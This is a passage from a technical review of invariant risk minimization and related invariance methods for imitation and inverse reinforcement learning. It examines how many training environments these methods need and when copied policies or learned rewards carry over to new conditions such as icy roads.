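They also left the nonlinear case open. They hoped to show that each new environment rules out one more degree of freedom, as in the linear case, but could not find an assumption that let them prove it. There was therefore no guarantee for neural networks that read images.

### More cues than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM fails. In their model, the outcome $y$ is 1 or −1, which can stand for braking or not braking. Two groups of features accompany it:

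$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e)$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same relation to $y$ in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ have their own means and noise level in each environment. The learner sees only the mixture $x$. It has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, so no failure can be due to a small sample.

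For a linear mixture, and barring special coincidences, IRM's best solution is the right invariant predictor if and only if $E > d_e$. With $d_e$ or fewer environments, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error, so IRM selects it.

A small example, not from the paper, shows why. Suppose braking has two visible side effects, a dashboard light and a dip of the bonnet. Their average strengths are 1 and 2 in the first town and 2 and 1 in the second, and each has a noise variance of 1. The best weight on each therefore changes between towns. But their sum has an average strength of 3 and a noise variance of 2 in both towns, so its best weight stays the same and IRM cannot distinguish it from a real cause.

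The table shows how often each predictor is right when we add a hazard signal with a strength of 1 and a variance of 1, and braking and not braking are equally common.

| Features used | Both training towns | New town without the cues | New town with the cues reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of light and dip | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| Hazard and sum | 99% | 67% | 7% |

IRM picks the last predictor, which has the lowest error in training. A third training town where both cues have a strength of 1 would rule it out, because the strengths would add up to 2 instead of 3. But a third town with strengths of 0 and 3 would not help, since they also add up to 3.

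The threshold comes from counting equations. When the noise is equal in every town, a combination of cues passes if its average strength is also equal in every town. This imposes $E-1$ equations on $d_e$ weights, so a nonzero solution must exist whenever $E-1 < d_e$. If the noise differs between towns, the equations change, but there are still $E-1$ of them.

### A predictor that is invariant only near its training data

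For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the average environmental features for each outcome in each training environment. Inside the balls, which contain nearly all the training data, the predictor they construct uses only the invariant features. Outside them, it uses all the features, with the weights that pooled training would choose.

IRMv1's penalty is almost the same for this predictor as for an invariant one. With a noise variance of 1 and balls of radius $\sqrt{2d_e}$, at most a fraction $e^{-d_e/8}$ of the training data falls outside the balls. For 100 environmental features, that is about four frames in a million, and the penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction. The predictor also has a lower error than an invariant one on those frames, because it uses more information.

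In a distant town, nearly every frame falls outside the balls. With 100 features, each ball has a radius of about 14. If the new town's averages are 20 away from the centre of every ball, fewer than one frame in a hundred million lands inside a given ball. Outside the balls, the predictor acts like the pooled one. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if the cues also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on more than 97% of these outside frames.

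They add that enough environments to cover the whole space would close this gap, but pooled training would then probably do just as well.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRMv1's objective, but not that training a neural network finds it. Kamath and colleagues also point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. Colored MNIST is a favourable case because it has two training environments and only one misleading feature, and the same two colours appear in both environments.

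### Cases where two environments are enough

IRM's threshold is partly a limit of the method. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the same linear model but also compare how widely the observations spread. Let the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the invariant and environmental features enter the observation. Among frames with the same outcome, the covariance in environment $e$ is

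$$\sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top$$

The first term is the same in every environment, so subtracting one environment's covariance from another's leaves a multiple of $BB^\top$. This reveals every direction that the environmental features occupy, and the learner can discard them all. Two environments with different noise levels are enough for any number of cues. In the example of the light and the dip, the noise levels are equal, so the difference is zero and the method finds no directions to discard.

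Another of their algorithms uses only averages and needs about $d_e/k + 1$ environments when there are $k$ possible outcomes, because each outcome provides a separate comparison. A policy with many separate actions therefore needs substantially fewer environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) also needs fewer environments than there are spurious dimensions, but in a linear model with what the paper calls "fairly special assumptions".

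Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* that one base environment and two others can be enough to identify an entire causal graph, even when the relations are nonlinear. Their method requires that the causal variables are recorded directly, that they have no hidden common causes, and that the noise affecting every variable changes between environments. Camera images don't record the causal variables directly, and the horn in the earlier example is the kind of hidden cause that their assumptions rule out.

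For a cause to be found, changing it also has to affect the outcome. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) simulates five environments in which the outcome can saturate, so that a shift in one cause stops shifts in the others from having an effect. The direct causes can then no longer be identified. Similarly, once a driver is braking as hard as possible for a pedestrian, a red traffic light makes no visible difference to the braking.

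Even when the data are enough to identify the causes, finding them may take too long. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that with two environments, deciding whether any useful linear invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time. This is a worst-case result, and particular problems may still be easy.

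### When the practical penalty picks the wrong predictor

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* describes a separate failure that adding more environments of the same kind does not fix. The ideal version of IRM allows any predictor on top of the representation, but IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by the same number would help.

The paper's simplest example has two signals and an outcome, each of which is either 1 or −1. In driving terms, $X_1$ is the hazard and $X_2$ is the light. The hazard differs from the outcome 10% of the time in every environment. The light differs from the outcome 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

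Let $a$ be the prediction when both signals are 1, and $b$ the prediction when the hazard is 1 and the light is −1. The predictions for the opposite signals are $-a$ and $-b$. If the light disagrees with a share $\beta$ of outcomes, the penalty is zero when

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a rule that satisfies the equation in two environments satisfies it for every $\beta$. Comparing the terms in $\beta$ gives either $a = b$ or $a + b = 1.25$. If $a = b$, the rule is either the correct one, $a = b = 0.8$, or one that always predicts zero. If $a + b = 1.25$, there are two more solutions, one of which is roughly $a = 0.96$ and $b = 0.29$.

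That extra rule depends on the light. Its predictions are overconfident when the signals agree and underconfident when they disagree, and the two errors cancel when all the predictions are rescaled together. The table gives half the average squared error in training and then in a test where the light disagrees 90% of the time.

| Rule | Training environments | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
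| Ideal IRM | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the rescaling check | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

With unlimited data, as here, two environments are enough for the ideal version. But the rescaling check also accepts the extra rule, which has lower training error and does worse on the test than pooled training. Raising $\lambda$ makes IRMv1 rely more on the light. Adding environments in which the light disagrees less than 28% of the time doesn't change the result. Training selects the correct rule only if the average disagreement is between about 29% and 71%. Pairing the first training environment with one where the light is random, and so disagrees half the time, would be enough because the average would be 35%.

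The practical damage is smaller than the table suggests, because all three rules have the same sign as the hazard. A policy that always took the more likely action would brake in the same frames under each rule. When the researchers trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these percentages, IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test error.

Limited data cause another problem, because sampling noise destroys exact invariance. In an example with three environments, changing the percentages by half a point or less made the strict rescaling version of IRM predict zero everywhere. IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ may tolerate the noise.

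The paper also proves that two environments can be enough. Suppose there are finitely many possible observations, and their probabilities vary between environments according to an analytic function, a very smooth kind of function. Then almost any two environments are enough for the ideal version of IRM to find the right set of invariant predictors. This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold, because finitely many observations can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and a false grouping is unlikely to match in two environments by chance. With continuous features, by contrast, a learner can adjust a combination until it matches, as with the light and the dip. If the probabilities vary continuously but not analytically, even infinitely many environments from one part of the range may not be enough.

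### Using a few labelled samples from the new environment

The results so far assume that the learner has no data from the environment where it will operate. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study what changes when it has a few labelled samples from that environment. Causal knowledge, even if incomplete, supplies a list of feature sets that might be invariant. The learner fits one linear predictor to each set on data from the training environments, then uses the new samples to choose among the predictors.

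How well this works depends on the gap between each candidate's error in the new environment and the best candidate's. With $R_Q(h_I)$ as the error of the predictor that uses feature set $I$, and $I^*$ as the best set, the gap is

$$\Delta_I = R_Q(h_I) - R_Q(h_{I^*})$$

If there are $M$ candidates and $n_Q$ new samples, the margin condition is

$$\Delta_I \gtrsim \frac{\log M}{n_Q} \quad \text{for every other candidate } I$$

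The symbol $\gtrsim$ means "at least a constant multiple of", so the condition requires the candidates to differ enough in the new environment for a small sample to tell them apart. The guarantee also needs plenty of old data, a best candidate that is itself good, and a minimum number of new samples that grows with the number of features. Kostin and colleagues prove a matching limit for two candidates. With fewer than about $1/\Delta$ samples, no algorithm can reliably get within $\Delta/8$ of the better one.

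Their worked example has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$. The outcome is the sum of the causes plus noise, and each symptom is the outcome plus noise. In the new environment, everything but the second symptom has shifted by an amount $t$. The average squared errors there are:

- 1 for the two causes
- 1/2 for the causes and the unshifted symptom
- $1/3 + t^2/9$ for all four features

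At $t = 3$, using all four features gives an error of 1.33, 0.83 above that of the best candidate, so a handful of samples can reveal the difference. At $t = 1.2$, the errors are 0.493 and 0.500. By the $1/\Delta$ rule, telling them apart takes over a hundred times as many samples, but the wrong choice adds only 0.007 to the error.

The example also shows that two environments may reveal little about the causes. Suppose the learner has two sets of old data that differ only in $X_1$. Every feature set that contains $X_1$ passes the invariance test, which leaves eight candidates. Invariant causal prediction returns only $X_1$ and misses the other cause. IRM keeps all four features because the old data give no reason to drop any of them. Neither predictor has a bounded error as $t$ grows. But the best set is among the eight candidates, and a few new samples can help to find it.

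In an experiment on gene-expression data with many unrecorded variables, no feature set passed the invariance test, so Kostin and colleagues had to use all 512 possible sets as candidates.

For imitation, the new samples would be a few expert demonstrations from the new town or hospital. They would help least with the copycat problem, because a policy that copies the dashboard light disagrees with the driver in only about 1% of frames, and a short recording of an expert in the new town could easily fail to show the difference.

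### What two environments can tell an imitator

Testing a feature in two environments can show that it is unreliable but cannot prove that it is reliable. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the known sufficient conditions for success in new environments cannot be verified with only a few training environments.

The causes are harder to find from images. If the light and the dip were separate entries in a table, a test of feature subsets would reject every subset that contained either one, because their weights change between towns. A network that takes images as input can form the sum directly. ICIL's classifier loss would not prevent this, because the sum has the same distribution in both towns. No statistical test on data from those two towns could show that the sum is less trustworthy than the hazard.

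More recordings from the same towns would not help either, since the theorems already assume unlimited data. The learner needs more environments, and how many depends on how many irrelevant ways images can vary. If 25 of the 30 numbers that summarized a frame of Pong were environmental and the linear model applied, IRM would need 26 environments. Bica and colleagues used at most 20 demonstrations per environment in their control tasks, and at that rate IRM would need 520 demonstrations. With five possible actions, Wang and colleagues' averaging method would need about six environments and 120 demonstrations. Real camera images vary in many more ways than Pong does.

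Each environment also has to differ from the others in a new way, and its experts have to follow the same rule as the experts elsewhere. Adding towns or hospitals makes it more likely that some drivers or doctors follow a different rule. An invariance method would then penalize the real causes along with the spurious ones.

### Choosing the differences deliberately

Supporters of invariance can reply that these thresholds assume environments that differ by accident, and that someone who can choose the differences may need far fewer environments. In the linear model with equal noise, two environments are enough for any number of cues if the cues are random in one of them. Random cues don't help predict braking, so a combination of cues that has the same relation to braking in both towns cannot lower the error in either. This follows from the equations above, though it is not in the paper by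 Rosenfeld and colleagues. Applying it to a car would mean wiring the dashboard light to a random switch and recording the driver again.

Randomizing the cues also makes the invariance penalty less important, because pooled training on the randomized recordings alone would produce a policy that ignores the cues. The penalty would then help only by letting the learner also use the ordinary recordings, which matters if randomized ones are scarce.

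Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much variety is worth. They let $\gamma$ stand for how much the spurious features differ between environments. In one linear setting, the number of samples needed from each environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $k$ of the $d$ dimensions are invariant and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling the differences between them cuts it to a quarter. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

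The formula still requires many environments. It assumes that the environments' averages differ in every spurious direction, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ averages can differ in at most $|\mathcal{E}|-1$ independent directions. It therefore applies only when there are more environments than spurious dimensions, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. With fewer environments, the result depends on whether the differences among them break the correlations that the policy would otherwise exploit.

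In the robot experiment with two viewpoints, one deliberately chosen extra object was enough to stop the robot from taking the shortcut. But deliberate changes can only test cues that somebody has thought of, and accidental differences between towns or hospitals sometimes reveal others.

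## What must stay fixed for a policy and for a reward to carry over

Even if an invariance method has enough environments and finds the expert's real reasons for acting, the resulting policy can fail in a new environment, because the same reasons may lead the expert to act differently there. A learned reward can be used to find the new action, but only under certain conditions of its own. The example of one driver facing all three kinds of change shows where each approach fails.

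### A driver on dry road and on ice

The example and its numbers do not come from a paper. An expert drives at $v = 20$ metres per second towards an obstacle, keeps up speed for as long as possible, and then brakes fully at the last safe moment. If $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road and $g = 9.81$ m/s² is gravity, the car needs this distance to stop:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

On a dry road with $\mu = 0.8$, that is 25.5 metres. On ice with $\mu = 0.2$, it is 102 metres.

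An imitation policy trained only on dry roads learns to brake 25.5 metres before the obstacle. Even if it perfectly ignores changes in scenery, such as new buildings or different light, it still brakes at 25.5 metres on ice and hits the obstacle at about 17 metres per second. Removing spurious cues could not have prevented the crash, because the distance to the obstacle is a genuine cause of the expert's braking.

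Now suppose the learner has the right reward, which subtracts 1 point for each metre between the car and the obstacle when braking starts, and 1,000 points for a collision. On the dry road, the best policy brakes at 25.5 metres. On the icy road, braking at 102 metres loses 102 points and braking any later loses at least 1,000. A learner that optimizes the same reward with the icy dynamics therefore brakes at 102 metres, although no expert demonstrated that.

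The copy can also succeed if it observes friction and the demonstrations cover enough different roads. It then learns how braking distance depends on friction, a relation that is the same on every road. If the demonstrations cover only frictions of 0.8 and 0.5, a straight line through the two braking distances gives 56 metres at a friction of 0.2, and the car hits the obstacle at 13 metres per second. With demonstrations at 0.1 and 0.3, a straight line gives 136 metres, and the car stops 34 metres short. The true curve bends upwards as friction falls, so a straight line makes the car brake earlier than necessary between known roads and too late beyond them.

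If friction varies but nobody records it, a copy that minimizes squared error on equal amounts of dry and icy data brakes at the average distance, 64 metres. It stops far too early on dry roads and still crashes on ice at 12 metres per second. As with the unrecorded horn, an invariance penalty could make the policy worse, because it would discourage the policy from using the distance to the obstacle, which is a real cause of braking.

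### Ways a reward can fail on the same road

Suppose a roadside post stood 25.5 metres before the obstacle in every demonstration, and the learned reward gives points for starting to brake at the post. This reward fits the dry-road recordings as well as the true reward does. On ice, even a planner with a perfect model of the car will brake at the post, because that earns the most points, and the car will crash at 17 metres per second. Optimizing again in the new environment does not help if the reward depends on incidental features of the demonstrations. The invariance penalties for rewards described earlier are meant to remove such dependencies.

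A reward that ignores background features can still weight its terms wrongly. On the dry road, any collision penalty above 25.5 points explains why the expert brakes. If the learner infers a penalty of 50 points, the best policy on ice never brakes, because stopping in time loses 102 points and crashing loses only 50. More dry-road recordings would not correct this error, but a single demonstration on ice would, because it shows that the expert will give up 102 points to avoid a collision.

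The learner also has to know how the new road behaves. If a planner with the right reward believes the friction is $\hat\mu$ when it is really some lower value $\mu$, the car hits the obstacle at

$$v\sqrt{1 - \mu/\hat\mu}$$

At about 9 metres per second, a planner that assumes a friction coefficient of 0.25 when the true value is 0.2 will crash. The policy copied from dry-road driving behaves exactly like a planner that has a perfect reward but assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8. A learner without a model has to practise, and without a simulator it would have to practise on the ice.

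Finally, suppose the car carries a patient who cannot tolerate a deceleration above 2 m/s². The driver should start braking gently at 100 metres, even on a dry road. The copy and the old reward both lead to full braking at 25.5 metres, with a deceleration almost four times the limit. Both could be trained to produce the new behaviour if some demonstrations included patients and the recordings showed which ones did. Without such data, the reward is easier to repair, because someone who knows about the patient can add a penalty for harsh braking and optimize again.

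### The conditions in general

Let $\pi^*(r, P)$ be the best policy for reward $r$ under dynamics $P$. The expert has the true reward $r$ and demonstrates under $P$, the learner infers a reward $\hat r$, and the new environment has dynamics $P'$. If the demonstrations are good enough to reproduce the expert's policy, the requirements are

$$\text{copy:}\quad \pi^*(r, P) = \pi^*(r, P') \qquad\qquad \text{reward:}\quad \pi^*(\hat r, P') = \pi^*(r, P')$$

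A copied policy carries over only if the old behaviour is still the best, whereas a learned reward only has to favour the right behaviour in the new environment, even if that behaviour is entirely new. In practice, the policy's inputs must also stay within the range that the demonstrations cover, and using the reward requires a model of $P'$ or practice in it. If the goal changes to $r'$, $r'$ replaces $r$ on the right of both equations, but the terms on the left contain no information about it.

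*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* describes a family of environments that meet the condition for a copied policy to carry over. The observations vary, but the hidden states, the dynamics and the reward are the same everywhere. One of its examples is a robot that washes dishes in kitchens with different wallpaper.

The paper also shows why a policy usually needs more inputs than a reward. In CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward at each step, but predicting later rewards also requires knowing how fast both are changing. The paper's method therefore keeps every variable that influences the reward directly or through later states. On the icy road, the collision penalty depends only on whether the car hits something, while a good policy needs speed, distance and friction, so a change in friction can make the policy wrong even though the reward is still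 correct.

Experiments by Villin and colleagues fit these conditions. In sets of ten environments whose dynamics all revealed the same information about the reward, copied policies did about as well as learned rewards. But in the more diverse sets described earlier, rewards learned from several environments did better.

### When demonstrations determine the reward

The post and the collision penalty are two examples of a general ambiguity. Fu and colleagues explain it with *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for moving to states with a higher value of some function $\Phi$:

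$$\hat r(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory, the bonuses cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state. The best policy is therefore the same for every $\Phi$, so we cannot tell these rewards apart using demonstrations from one environment.

Potential shaping also explains why AIRL's reward transferred poorly when it depended on the action. Such a reward can contain the bonus $\gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$, where $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ led to from state $s$ during training. This bonus no longer cancels if the action leads to a different state in the new environment. Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward that depends only on the state avoids this problem if the true reward also depends only on the state and the dynamics meet a technical condition.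 Conversely, they prove that a reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when rewards are less restricted, no method can guarantee that a reward learned under one set of dynamics has the right optimal policies under another. This holds for a wide class of assumptions about how experts choose their actions. The same problem arises if only the discount factor changes, even slightly. A particular reward may still transfer well, however.

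A second expert can remove much of the ambiguity, but only if the two environments differ in a useful way. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a two-state example in which the expert is rewarded for being in state 1. In both training environments, the expert's actions barely affect its next state, so it acts almost at random, and a reward with the opposite sign explains its behaviour nearly as well as the true one. This pair of environments would have passed an earlier theoretical test, which assumed perfect knowledge of both experts' policies.

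In the new environment, the agent can stay in state 1 indefinitely. An agent that maximizes the reversed reward leaves state 1 at every opportunity, so it spends only half its time there, if we ignore the randomness the paper builds into its agents. The paper replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much the dynamics differ, and shows that one environment can be enough when the dynamics change only slightly.

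Villin and colleagues divide the loss in a new environment into a part that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows and a bias from aspects of the reward that cannot be inferred under any of the training dynamics. More demonstrations from the training environments do not reduce this bias. The icy road example has this bias because we cannot tell from dry-road recordings whether the collision penalty exceeds 102 points.

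Their remedy is to choose where the expert demonstrates. In tests with sets of 100 random mazes, a learner that always picked the most informative maze needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. The first learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. With no goal to reach, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the other squares were worth the same.

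### Invariant policies when the learner can see rewards

The strongest guarantees for invariant policies come from problems where the data include rewards. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies contextual bandits, where an agent sees some features, makes one decision and receives a reward, and the decision does not affect what the agent sees next. The data come from several environments, and some variables that affect the reward are hidden.

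A simplified version of their example shows the danger. Let $U$ be an unrecorded genetic score and $X$ a blood test. Drug A changes a patient's health by $U$, and drug B changes it by $-U$. The test is related to the gene by

$$X = \gamma_e U + \text{noise}$$

where $\gamma_e$ depends on the continent, and both $U$ and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1. On a continent where $\gamma_e = 1$, the best rule gives drug A to patients with a positive test result, for an average benefit of 0.56. On a continent where $\gamma_e = -1$, the same rule does an average harm of 0.56. A policy that ignores the test has an average benefit of 0 on both.

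Saengkyongam and colleagues look for a set of features whose relation to the reward is the same in every environment, then choose the best policy that uses only such a set. They prove that this policy does at least as well in every environment as always taking the same action. It also has the best worst-case reward of any policy if, in some possible environments, the unstable features carry no information about the hidden variables. This condition would fail if $\gamma_e$ always lay between 0.5 and 1.5. The rule based on the blood test would then have an average benefit of at least 0.36 in every environment, so ignoring the test would be a mistake.

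They checked the theory in a simulation with one stable and one unstable feature. They trained policies on 10,000 observations from either two or six environments, then tested them in many unseen ones. They measured regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for that environment. The invariant policy's worst regret stayed bounded, while the policy that used both features could do much worse in environments far from the training ones. In this test they specified which feature was stable. In another, the learner had to identify it, and with more data it more often rejected every set of features except the right one.

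If there are no hidden variables, pooling the data and using every feature provably gives the best worst-case policy, so an invariance method isn't needed. The proof assumes that the features precede the decision and that every combination of them can occur in every environment. This result weakens the case for ICIL, which assumes that there are no hidden confounders. Even then, an invariance method can still help when data is limited or when some cues are caused by the expert's action, such as the dashboard light.

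Invariant policies had mixed results on real data. Saengkyongam and colleagues used records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies by patient. They grouped 21 research teams into four clusters that roughly matched continents, trained on three and tested on the fourth. The reward measured how close a low, medium or high dose came to the patient's known best dose, though the printed formula lacks the minus sign this requires. On the original data, the invariant policy did no better than the ordinary ones. They then replaced two genetic features with a planted predictor whose relation to those features varied between clusters. The invariant policy did better in most of these tests, but in one of the four it failed to discard the planted predictor.

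### Stable effects instead of stable outcomes

Requiring the whole relation between features and reward to be stable can be too strict. A policy only has to know which action is better, so anything that raises or lowers the outcome of every action equally is irrelevant. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, therefore ask only that the effect of each action be stable. In their example, the outcome is

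$$Y = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + \text{noise}$$

where $T$ is 1 with treatment and 0 without, $U$ is hidden, and $e$ is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other. The term $2e$ shifts every outcome by 4 between the environments, so no set of features has a stable relation to the outcome. But for a patient with $X = x$, treatment changes the expected outcome by $1 + x$ in both. The best rule is to treat whenever $x$ is above −1, and it carries over unchanged.

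Under assumptions similar to those in the 2021 paper, the best policy based on stable effects again beats any fixed action and has the best worst-case result, this time measured against a baseline treatment.

The difference mattered in data from HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of a phone app that sent people suggestions to take a walk. The researchers treated 27 users as separate environments. The outcome was the number of steps in the next half hour, on a logarithmic scale. No set of features had a stable relation to the outcome, but five sets had a stable relation to the effect of a suggestion. None of the five included how often a person used the app.

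The team then left out one user at a time. For 17 of the 27 users, the policy based on stable effects did better than a policy that used every feature, though the average improvement was slight. Since the trial was over, the team simulated each left-out user's response with a model fitted to that person's data.

On the icy road, the effect of braking at a given distance changes with friction, so it is stable only if friction is among the features. The weaker condition allows the baseline to change, but not the effects of the actions.

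### One policy that is optimal everywhere

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) extends the idea to tasks with many steps. It adapts IRM by replacing prediction error with reward. In practice, it uses the averaging method of Ahuja and colleagues, with a policy for each environment in place of a classifier. The method assumes that the differences between training environments do not change the best actions.

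In one test, a robot that had to open a door with a key trained with red and green keys and then faced grey ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning and the invariant method both averaged a reward of 0.94 in training, but with grey keys they averaged 0.80 and 0.85 respectively. The ordinary learner had the true reward, which does not depend on colour. A policy can therefore depend on spurious cues even when its reward does not, unless the learner optimizes that reward again in the environment where the policy will run.

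The door-opening test changed the dynamics. A simulated robot with a hook for a hand trained on doors with a hinge friction of 0 or 0.1, then tried to open doors with much stiffer hinges.

| Hinge friction | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.6% | 94.0% | 89.8% | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Invariant method | 99.0% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 87.4% | 81.0% |

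The gains are 2 to 4 percentage points, which is less than the variation across the five training runs on the stiffest doors. How the robot opened the doors is more informative. With the invariant method, it hooked the handle in all five runs. With the ordinary method, it pushed with the outside of the hook in three runs, which works on loose hinges but is less reliable on stiff ones.

Hooking the handle is a good way to open a door at any friction, so one policy can work in every environment. Braking is different because no single braking distance is best on both dry road and ice. A driver who always brakes at 102 metres is safe on both but stops 76 metres short on the dry road. Sonar and colleagues leave guarantees for new environments to future work.

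### What an imitator can use

An imitator sees the expert's actions but not the rewards, so it cannot run these methods as they stand. It can test whether the relation between features and actions is stable, but this test can give a different answer. Suppose doctors on every continent give drug A after a positive blood test, even where $\gamma_e = -1$ and the rule does harm. The relation between the blood result and the doctors' decisions is stable, so an invariant policy that imitates them will match their decisions everywhere and harm the same patients. For an imitator, the worst-case guarantee of Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore applies to reward only if the expert's rule is right in the new environment.

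Effect-invariance carries over better, at least for single decisions, if experts are somewhat random in the way that maximum-entropy IRL assumes. In the example with treatment effect $1 + x$, such an expert treats a patient with probability

$$P(T = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1 + x)}}$$

Everything that affects both options equally cancels out, including the shift between environments, so the expert treats 50% of patients with $x = -1$ and 73% of those with $x = 0$ in both environments. Action frequencies are then stable if and only if the effects are stable. This calculation is not in the paper.

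If the expert always takes the best action, its choices show which option is better but not by how much. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that a stable best action is not enough for their guarantees. One likely reason is that their method chooses among several stable sets of features by comparing the benefit each set's policy would bring.

Invariant Policy Optimization needs a reward throughout training. If the reward is replaced with accuracy at predicting the expert's actions, the objective becomes IRM applied to cloning, which barely helped in the tests by Bica and colleagues. An imitator could infer a reward and then train an invariant policy on it, but it would first have to meet the conditions for inferring the reward correctly.

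| What changes | A copied policy works if | A learned reward works if |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant features | It ignores them and still recognizes the relevant ones | The reward ignores them, and so does the policy trained on it |
| Dynamics | The expert's rule is still right, and the demonstrations cover the new inputs | The demonstrations determined the reward well enough, and the learner has a model or can practise |
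| Goal | The demonstrations include the new goal, and the inputs identify it | The same holds, or someone who knows the new goal edits the reward |
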